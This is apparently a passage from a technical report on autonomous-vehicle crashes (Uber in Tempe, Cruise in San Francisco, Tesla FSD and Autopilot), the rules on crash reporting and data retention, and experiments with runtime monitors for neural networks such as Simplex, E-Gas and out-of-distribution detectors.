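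The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted where an object would go from a typical goal for that class and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

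| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
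| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, and the software tracked her until the crash but never classed her as a pedestrian. She was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed her class, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's lane. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

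The car recorded no sensor or system fault during the trip. Each label was an ordinary output, and the failure is visible only in the sequence of labels.

### One second without braking

Uber had limited its software's braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision would require exceeding these limits, the software began what Uber called "action suppression", a one-second pause before any braking. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms from the experimental software could make the car brake or swerve violently.

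The car did not alert the operator when the pause began, 1.2 seconds before impact. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the pause did less harm than the late prediction. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and moving at 43 mph. Under Uber's braking limits, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so even without the pause it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Braking as hard as the road surface allowed would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, or at least made the impact much slower. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classed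 her as a bicycle, the car would have had nearly 50 metres left and needed about 42 to stop within Uber's limits.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system would probably have done somewhat worse. Still, Uber had removed an independent safeguard, much as AECL did with the Therac-25. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and turned Volvo's braking back on.

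The operator was the remaining safeguard. Video from inside the car showed she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

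### Replaying the crash on newer software

Stored sensor data also allowed a test that nobody could perform on Jean Bookout's Camry. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the Tempe data through the September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's tracking history when its class changed and no longer paused before braking. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

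The new software's success on a recording of the crash is good evidence that the old software, rather than darkness or poor sensors, caused the late response. But it is weak evidence that the new version was safe, because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software. Success on one recording does not show how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

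A code review could have found part of the problem. Programmers had written the rules that discarded the tracking history and delayed braking, and a reviewer could have objected to both. But discarding the history does little harm if an object's class rarely changes. How often it changes depends on the classifier, which is normally a trained model, and a reviewer could not have learned from its code that it would switch between three classes for a woman with a bicycle on a dark road. Finding that out required running the software on recordings of people like her.

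### San Francisco, 2023: a collision misread as a side impact

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Luu's notes on the later investigation, the taxi hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her stuck underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

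After the crash, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Koopman (2024), who had testified against Toyota, based his analysis of the crash on their reports. Exponent's report is redacted. Outside experts could therefore study the crash in detail, but only from evidence that Cruise's consultants had selected and Cruise had released.

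Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, in which another car hit a woman. The robotaxi's sensors detected that collision, and it slowed slightly just before hitting her itself. Its lidar object detection then stopped detecting her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that followed. The software lost track of where the woman was, registered the wrong part of the robotaxi as the point of impact, and got the robotaxi's own position wrong.

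The second error was critical because the software treated the collision as a side impact. After a minor scrape, a driverless car should usually pull over to avoid blocking traffic, and Cruise had programmed its cars to do this. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A human driver who had just hit somebody and could no longer see them would get out and look for them.

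Reading the code would have been even less useful here than in Tempe. The taxi followed a sensible rule to pull over after a side impact, but the software had wrongly classified this collision as one. Investigators found the error by comparing the software's record of the impact with the camera and lidar recordings. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after a collision like this one.

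### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise had the recordings within hours, so technical difficulty had little to do with its delay in explaining the crash. Company representatives met regulators the next morning. They planned to show a 45-second video that included the dragging, but "internet connectivity issues" let only part of it through, according to Electrek (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at that first meeting.

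NHTSA requires a series of reports after such crashes, and Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) noted in his comments on the Quinn Emanuel investigation. He also pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted those of General Motors.

A judge at California's utilities regulator directed Cruise to file the investigation report (Cruise, 2024), and the company published it in late January 2024. The law firm concluded that Cruise had not intended to deceive regulators (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*, 2024). That conclusion now looks too generous, because Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted to US prosecutors that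 it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

### Tesla: cameras that cannot see, and software that does not notice

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Uber and Cruise used lidar, whereas FSD relies on cameras alone, which low sun, fog or dust can blind. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor like those researchers test in laboratories, and it is installed in millions of cars.

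NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. When the investigation moved to its next stage on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. In similar crashes found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents.

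Two of the findings concern Tesla's own data:

- Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it sent NHTSA a report on that crash. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes, so six would probably have happened anyway.
- Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD switched on in a uniform way. NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting, so nine may be too low a count.

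NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to Tesla, contains 24 numbered requests. One is for the logic that detects poor visibility, which is roughly what the teams reading Toyota's code were looking for. Many of the others are for things that Toyota's investigators had no reason to request. NHTSA asks for the size of the detector's training sets and the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, with ten randomly chosen examples of each condition. It also asks for the threshold at which the detector triggers, and how often the detector was right and wrong, both when it triggered and when it did not. For every crash, NHTSA asks for the software version, the logs, the video and an image of the car's planned path.

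These requests reflect how such a detector fails. If few of its training images showed glare, it may miss glare even if its code is sound. Its threshold can also cause too many false alerts. Suppose that glare blinds the cameras for one minute in every thousand, and that the detector catches 90 percent of those minutes but also raises an alert in 1 percent of clear ones. In a thousand minutes it would give about ten false alerts and one correct one. Drivers would learn to ignore it, as the Therac-25's operators learned to ignore "malfunction" messages, and the manufacturer would be tempted to make it less sensitive or less intrusive. In its letter, NHTSA asks about both kinds of change. It requests details of every update that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

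NHTSA also asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates. Injury reports on medical devices lack a comparable measure of use. NHTSA requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras.

In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also states, in a footnote on its website, that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous. Drivers can't give these claims and the footnote equal weight. NHTSA asked Tesla whether 15 of its public statements about FSD, most of them social media posts, imply more capability than the system has.

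Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA let Tesla postpone eight answers, including the details of individual crashes, to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Just Auto explains that NHTSA must complete this stage, called an engineering analysis, before it can pursue a recall. By mid-October, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

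### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Regulators can at least demand a manufacturer's data, but people injured in a crash have to sue to get it. A case about Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system, shows how that can go wrong.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded.

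Tesla said that it did not have key data from a fatal crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs recovered a chip from the car and hired a hacker known as greentheonly to decode it. Working from a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, he found the key data within minutes, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The system had marked the data for deletion. He also confirmed that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" from the car moments after the crash. Tesla later told the court that the data was on its own servers.

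Whether Tesla hid the data or lost track of it, the plaintiffs did not have it until they found someone able to read the chip. Access to Autopilot's code would not have helped, because they needed to know what the car had recorded on the evening of the crash.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School (2025). It awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blames the driver and told Reuters that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the judgment in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law*. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence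 "more than supported" the verdict, and Tesla was expected to appeal, according to Carrier Management (2026).

The verdict is better evidence about Tesla's responsibility than about Autopilot itself. McGee admitted that he was not watching the road, and the jury gave him two-thirds of the blame. The jury's finding against Tesla rested partly on how the company had advertised Autopilot, so it does not establish that the perception software was defective.

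### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA learned of most of the FSD crashes through its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes that involve self-driving or driver-assistance systems. Until then the agency had depended on complaints, and a driver may not know whether the software was on at the moment of impact. The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's April 2025 revision, which took effect that June, allows five days and no longer requires reports of some less serious crashes that involve only driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed over control just before the collision.

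The deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash, so the counts are hard to compare between manufacturers. A company whose cars send data to its servers learns of crashes that another company would hear about only from a customer or a lawyer.

The order also depends on companies' own record-keeping. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports described crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Tesla had submitted many of these reports in a single batch. It attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. According to Carrier Management (2025), NHTSA wanted to establish the cause and extent of the delays. In October, the agency followed up with detailed questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

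### Which data cars must store

Reporting a crash does not preserve the evidence about it. The federal rules on crash recorders cover the car's speed and the driver's use of the pedals, but not the software's labels and predictions, which explained the crash in Tempe. But for autonomous cars that California approves for public use, the state's vehicle code requires a separate device that stores sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and kept for three years.

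In Tempe, 30 seconds of sensor data would have been more than enough, since the whole sequence lasted 5.6 seconds. With Cruise, the worst failure came after the collision, and a requirement to keep data from before the impact does not clearly cover it. Sensor data also does not include the software's labels. To recover them, investigators would have to feed the data back into the same software version, which only the manufacturer has. The California requirement does not apply to FSD or Autopilot, because state law does not count a system that needs a supervising driver as autonomous.

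UN Regulation No. 157, which the European Union and Japan apply but the United States does not, requires cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane to keep a time-stamped log of events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. The log can show who was in control, which is often the first thing a court needs to know. It would not have explained the crash in Tempe, because it would record "system on" whether the software had classed the woman as a pedestrian or as a stationary object.

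## Experiments with monitors that watch a neural network at run time

Preventing a crash like the one in Tempe requires catching the wrong label while the car is still moving. A runtime monitor is meant to do this by checking a component while it works and overriding it if necessary. Engineers have put such separate monitors around ordinary control software for decades. Some of their designs work equally well around a neural network, but others need a written rule for the right output, and nobody can write such a rule for labeling a camera image.

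### Watchdogs, plausibility checks and voting

Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, listed possible faults in an automated car and ways to detect each one. For a crashed or frozen program, they proposed watchdogs and heartbeats (regular signals a program sends while running). For a missed or falsely detected object, they proposed comparison with other kinds of sensor or with a separate safety channel, and a check that the car is driving in conditions it was designed for.

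A watchdog timer cannot detect that a neural network has missed a pedestrian, because the network does the same multiplications and finishes on time whether or not it detects one. Toyota's watchdog failed to detect most dead tasks, but even a perfect watchdog would not have triggered in the Tempe crash, where the car recorded no system fault.

A question-and-answer watchdog is a separate chip that questions the main processor to test whether it still works correctly, as the engineer nvdungx explains in *EGAS Architecture Concept*. The chip can therefore also catch a processor that runs but miscalculates. Engineers could test a network in the same way by regularly feeding it a stored image with a known answer. A wrong answer would expose damaged weights, but a right answer would be only weak evidence that the network will handle the next real image correctly.

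Range and plausibility checks catch outputs that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian nine metres tall or a lorry that exists for a single frame. They can also catch a label that keeps changing, so such a check might have flagged the woman in Tempe, whom the software alternately labelled "vehicle" and "other". *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that checks a perception system against formal rules about the confidence and consistency of its detections, and reports that the monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the system itself had not signalled, with no false alarms in 100 normal runs.

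These results are good, but the test was small. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 79 and 99 percent. With 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. Rules about detections also cannot flag an object that the network never detects.

Voting is the traditional protection in aviation. The Boeing 777's flight controls use three redundant channels and a voter that picks the majority answer, which Fu and colleagues consider too expensive for cars. A bigger problem with neural networks is that they may make the same mistakes. Suppose three networks each miss 1 percent of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, at least two of the three would miss the same pedestrian only about 3 times in 10,000, so voting would cut the misses by a factor of more than 30. But if half of each network's misses were pedestrians that all three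 miss, perhaps people in wheelchairs, the majority would still miss about 50 in 10,000, so voting would remove only about half of the misses while tripling the computing.

ISO/IEC (2024) adds that models trained on the same data are also poor checks on one another in testing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that the channels should use different algorithms or sensors. For example, glare that interferes with a camera does not affect radar.

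### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture is meant to keep a machine safe without requiring proof that its complex controller is correct. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. In a car, it might do nothing but brake.

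The monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, the brakes can slow the car at a rate *a*, and the monitor checks every *t* seconds. The monitor should switch when the gap is no longer greater than

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

The first term is the distance the car covers before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 7 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, this comes to 2 + 28.6, or about 31 metres. A real monitor would also allow for slow brakes and for a network that accelerates just before the next check. For more complicated machines, reachability analysis calculates all the states the machine could reach in the next moments, and the monitor switches if any of them is unsafe.

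This design protects against faults that nobody has thought of, because its calculation does not depend on why the network misbehaved. AECL's last-minute circuit for the Therac-25, which cut off the beam after one abnormal pulse, worked on the same principle. The monitor may also check the network's proposed actions. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it checks both the vehicle's state and the action that a learned steering controller proposes, and a conventional controller takes over if the action is unsafe.

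But the calculation needs a trustworthy distance. If the distance comes from the network that missed the pedestrian, the monitor will apply a correct formula to a wrong number. Simplex therefore suits a network that decides how to steer or brake much better than one that interprets images. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the design to perception, where the backup must find obstacles in a different way. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have served roughly as that kind of backup at Tempe.

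The simple controller also needs a safe action to take, which may not exist. An airliner in flight can't stop the way a car usually can, and even a cautious manoeuvre can do harm, as when Cruise's taxi dragged a woman along the road. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each product. If they set it too cautiously, the simple controller will take over so often that the network is of little use.

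### The three levels in an engine controller

Many engine controllers use a scheme called E-Gas, after the electronic accelerator pedal. A working group of German car manufacturers wrote it, and Texas Instruments, which makes chips for such controllers, recommends it for other systems that it fits. Its levels are:

- Level 1 runs the engine and checks the sensors and actuators.
- Level 2 watches the Level 1 software. It works out separately whether the engine command is permissible and reacts if it isn't.
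- Level 3 is a separate piece of hardware that checks the processor itself with the question-and-answer watchdog.

A Level 2 check can be simple because a wrong engine command is easy to define. *Research on Torque Management Safety Monitoring Control for Hybrid Vehicles* describes a monitor that calculates how much torque, or turning force, the driver's pedal input allows. It then checks whether the actual torque demand is reasonable and moves the car to a safe state if it is not.

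Reactions to a fault come in stages. A patent, *Method and device for monitoring and controlling a vehicle engine*, lists a limp mode that caps the speed, a stop mode that shuts the engine down, and a reset of the computer. According to nvdungx, the E-Gas guidelines require a fault to persist before the controller confirms it, and require the car to test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle.

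If a manufacturer replaced the Level 1 software with a neural network that chose the torque, Level 2 would work as well as before, because it could still calculate a limit from the pedal. Level 2 cannot calculate such a limit for a network that takes its input from a camera.

The patent adds a fourth module, a simplified copy of the engine software. If the main software's command differs from the copy's by more than a few percent, and Level 3 has found no fault in the monitor, the engine follows the copy's command. This resembles Simplex, except that Simplex lets the commands differ until the difference becomes dangerous. The patent's rule would work badly for a learned controller, because manufacturers use a network to do better than the simple formula, so its commands will often differ from the formula's.

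### Monitors for learned models

Because engineers cannot specify the right answer for an image, researchers have looked for signs that a network is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they are meant to detect. Some check whether the product is operating in the conditions its designers specified, such as an aircraft's angle of approach. Others check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The rest check the model's output or internal values for signs that it is failing.

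Uncertainty estimates are a familiar signal for run-time monitors. The one that takes the least computation is the network's own confidence score. Another method runs several networks on the same input, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measures how much the outputs differ. This takes more computation, and it misses an error when all the runs make the same mistake.

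Monitors can check a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, wants monitors to cover this internal representation as well as the input and the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes to identify the internal features on which a landing model relies and to discard any answer it gives without them. This test could reject a confident answer even when the photograph looks ordinary.

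One simple detector compares a new input with inputs that the network handled well. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used it as a baseline for a lidar system that detects vehicles and pedestrians. They summarised the network's internal values for each frame as a list of 3,200 numbers, and kept the lists for training frames in which the network had missed nothing. For a new frame, the detector finds the *k* most similar lists and calculates a score

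*s* = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₖ²) / *k*

where each *d* is the distance from the new list to one of those neighbours. It raises an alarm if *s* exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, the good frames were (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and *k* was 2. A new frame at (1, 1.5) is half a unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its score is 0.25. A frame at (4, 5) has squared distances of 18 and 20 to its two nearest, so its score is 19. Yatbaz and colleagues used the 50 nearest frames. Engineers usually set the threshold so that a small share of good frames, perhaps 5 percent, would exceed it.

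### Missed objects on the road

The lidar experiment used NuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each monitor had to flag every frame in which the network had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well each monitor separated these frames from the others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

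| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of the bad frames |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | 0.436 | 96% of good frames |
| Distance to the 50 nearest good frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The confidence score did worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects that the network misses and more that it detects with high confidence. A missed pedestrian has no score, so the frame's highest score usually comes from another object.

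Training a second, small network on the internal values worked better. Even so, a monitor that caught 95 percent of the bad frames would raise an alarm in nearly four frames out of five, and only 18 percent of its alarms would be real, compared with 15 percent if frames were picked at random. Lowering the target to half of the bad frames would reduce false alarms to 24 percent of good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

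### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Dario and colleagues tested all three of their categories on one task, finding the runway in pictures taken during a landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error on 20.2 percent of the test images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

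They then ran three monitors in sequence. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified approach. Another compared four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with their usual ranges in the training data. The last checked whether the network's internal values lay within "boxes" drawn around the values from its correct training detections. Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all images: dangerous images that the monitor rejected (safety gain), dangerous images that it let through (residual hazard), and good images that it rejected (availability cost). The table converts their figures into rates.

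| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would also give about 20 percent in the last column, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the images. So the two monitors that looked for unusual conditions were barely better than chance at finding the model's mistakes. They may still have done their own job properly, because a pilot shouldn't rely on a system outside the conditions its makers tested it in. But the model often handles unfamiliar images well, and many of its errors occur on images that look normal.

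The monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance, though it missed four errors in five. The three monitors together caught about half of the errors and unnecessarily rejected 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues judged this availability too low for safety-critical use.

The results changed when the images were damaged with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the image-properties monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image, which is the right response to a broken camera. In the thickest fog, the monitor rejected 95 percent of the images, although the model was still right on 71 percent. With one moderate kind of blur, it caught only about one error in six. The monitor of internal values missed most errors in all of these tests, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

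### Why most alarms would be false

Those test sets are full of errors. A product good enough to sell should fail much less often, which makes the alarms worse. Suppose a network fails on 1 of every 10,000 inputs, and a monitor detects 95 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other inputs. Out of a million inputs:

- The network fails on 100, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
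- The network handles 999,900 correctly, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 9,999 of these.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs on which the network fails, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A camera that takes ten frames a second records a million frames in about 28 hours of driving, so an alarm would occur every ten seconds, and drivers would soon ignore it. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1 in 10,500 with no loss of detection.

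Engineers have several ways to raise the share without a better monitor. This table applies them to the same million inputs, with illustrative assumptions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two monitors must agree, and their errors are independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two monitors must agree, but they share half of their false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 2% |
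| The alarm must last for three frames, and false alarms are independent | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| The alarm must last for three frames, but a tenth of false alarms do | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The alarm counts only when something is near the car's path | 19 | 200 | 9% |

Combining monitors helps only if both must flag an input before it is rejected. Dario and colleagues rejected an image if any one monitor flagged it, which caught more errors but also accumulated the false alarms of every monitor. Requiring both to flag an input works well when the monitors make different mistakes, such as a radar and a check on the camera network's internal values. Two monitors that both react to low sun will mostly raise the same false alarms.

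Persistence is easy to add, and the E-Gas scheme already relies on it. The 99 percent in the table is unrealistic, because successive frames are nearly identical and whatever fooled the monitor once will probably fool it again. The lidar experiment suggests the real benefit is smaller. Using four frames instead of one cut false alarms from 82 to 76 percent, and did not cut them at all in a version that used more of the network's layers. Persistence also delays the response. Uber's system paused for one second before braking to wait out false alarms, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that time.

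Acting only when the output would be dangerous seems the most promising of these methods for a car. The last row of the table assumes that a fifth of the failures, but only 2 percent of ordinary frames, occur when something is near the car's path. The monitor then ignores 76 real failures, and the car would have been safe in all of them. This method relies on the same reasoning as Simplex and has the same weakness, because something other than the network has to establish that the path is clear.

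The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the rule that triggers it. If an alarm makes the car brake hard, one false alarm an hour is too many and may cause a rear-end collision. Passengers might not notice ten an hour if the car only leaves a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

### Detecting drift without the right answers

Detecting drift requires a different kind of monitor, because each input may look normal on its own. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes detecting unfamiliar individual inputs from detecting shifts in the data as a whole. Suppose a hospital's new ultrasound probe makes images brighter by a fifth of a standard deviation, the normal variation between images. Nobody would notice that in one image. But the average of 400 images normally varies by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the shift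 is four times the average's usual variation.

The same arithmetic produces false alarms. With 10,000 images, a change of a twenty-fifth of a standard deviation stands out just as clearly, though it probably makes no difference to the model. Measuring the model's accuracy directly would help, but the right answers often arrive late or never. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for medical AI, notes that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the same criticism of shift detectors in general.

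*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared ways to monitor a large neural network that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. Some detectors looked for changes in the network's inputs or internal activations, while another monitor estimated the network's error. All of them had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on a familiar reference channel.

On a type of channel new to the network, its error was almost the same as on the reference channel, yet the activation detector flagged 59 percent of the time windows. The input detector flagged 43 percent of the windows on another channel, where the network was more accurate than on the reference. It flagged only 13 percent when long echoes severely degraded the network's performance on a familiar type of channel. Movement at 60 km/h raised the error to as much as 2.7 times the reference level, and the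 activation detector missed it.

The input detector raised alarms more than three times as often when nothing was wrong as when the network was failing badly. The paper concludes that estimating the error gives a more reliable signal than measuring novelty. Estimating the error is easier in radio, where transmitters regularly send reference signals that the receiver already has a copy of, than in a hospital, where the stream of scans includes no equivalent.

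*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much a shift in the data harms a model's accuracy when the correct answers for the new data are unknown. The method reproduces the shift in older data with known answers, then measures the model's accuracy on that data. For example, suppose a model errs on 5 percent of patients under 65 and 15 percent of older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 30 to 60 percent, its overall error rate should rise from 8 to 11 percent.

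This works only if the patients have really changed. A fault in the hospital's software that enters wrong birth dates could cause the same shift in recorded ages. The engineers would then have to corrupt the ages in the old data in the same way, and the remedy would be to repair the software, not the model. In tests on real data with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The method still assumes that patients with the same characteristics are as hard to diagnose as before, which may not hold if a new disease appears.

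### From test set to product

None of these experiments measured whether a monitor prevents accidents. Researchers ran the monitors on recordings or synthetic images, where an alarm doesn't affect what happens next. On the road, an alarm makes the car slow down, which changes what its cameras record next and how other drivers behave. To learn whether the alarms do more good than harm, a manufacturer would have to compare crashes and sudden stops in cars with and without the monitor.

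The test data were also easier than ordinary use in some respects. Dario and colleagues used only the synthetic images in their collection, not the real footage, and their data didn't include weather information. Yatbaz and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on drives from the same collection. NHTSA's findings about Tesla's detector of degraded cameras suggest that ordinary driving can be much harder.

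A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, as the badly placed probes at Taum Sauk did. E-Gas guards against this by regularly testing its shut-off paths. A similar test for a learned monitor might feed it a recording from a blinded camera each time the car starts and check that it raises an alarm.

Proving that a monitor is good enough also takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, engineers need about 30,000 inputs without a single false alarm. Each input has to come from a separate scene, because frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Measuring how many failures the monitor detects takes even more data, because if the network fails on 1 input in 10,000, engineers have to label a million inputs to find about 100 failures. Academic researchers seldom have the resources for that, but a manufacturer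 that collects recordings from hundreds of thousands of cars does.

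## Rules and surveys: who monitors AI inside products after sale

A manufacturer with recordings from hundreds of thousands of cars can find out how often its software fails, but whether the law requires it to do so depends on the product and the country. As of December 2026, most rules specific to embedded AI components are either voluntary or not yet binding. In the meantime, older product laws apply, which mainly require companies to report harm that somebody has already noticed.

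### Medical devices in the United States

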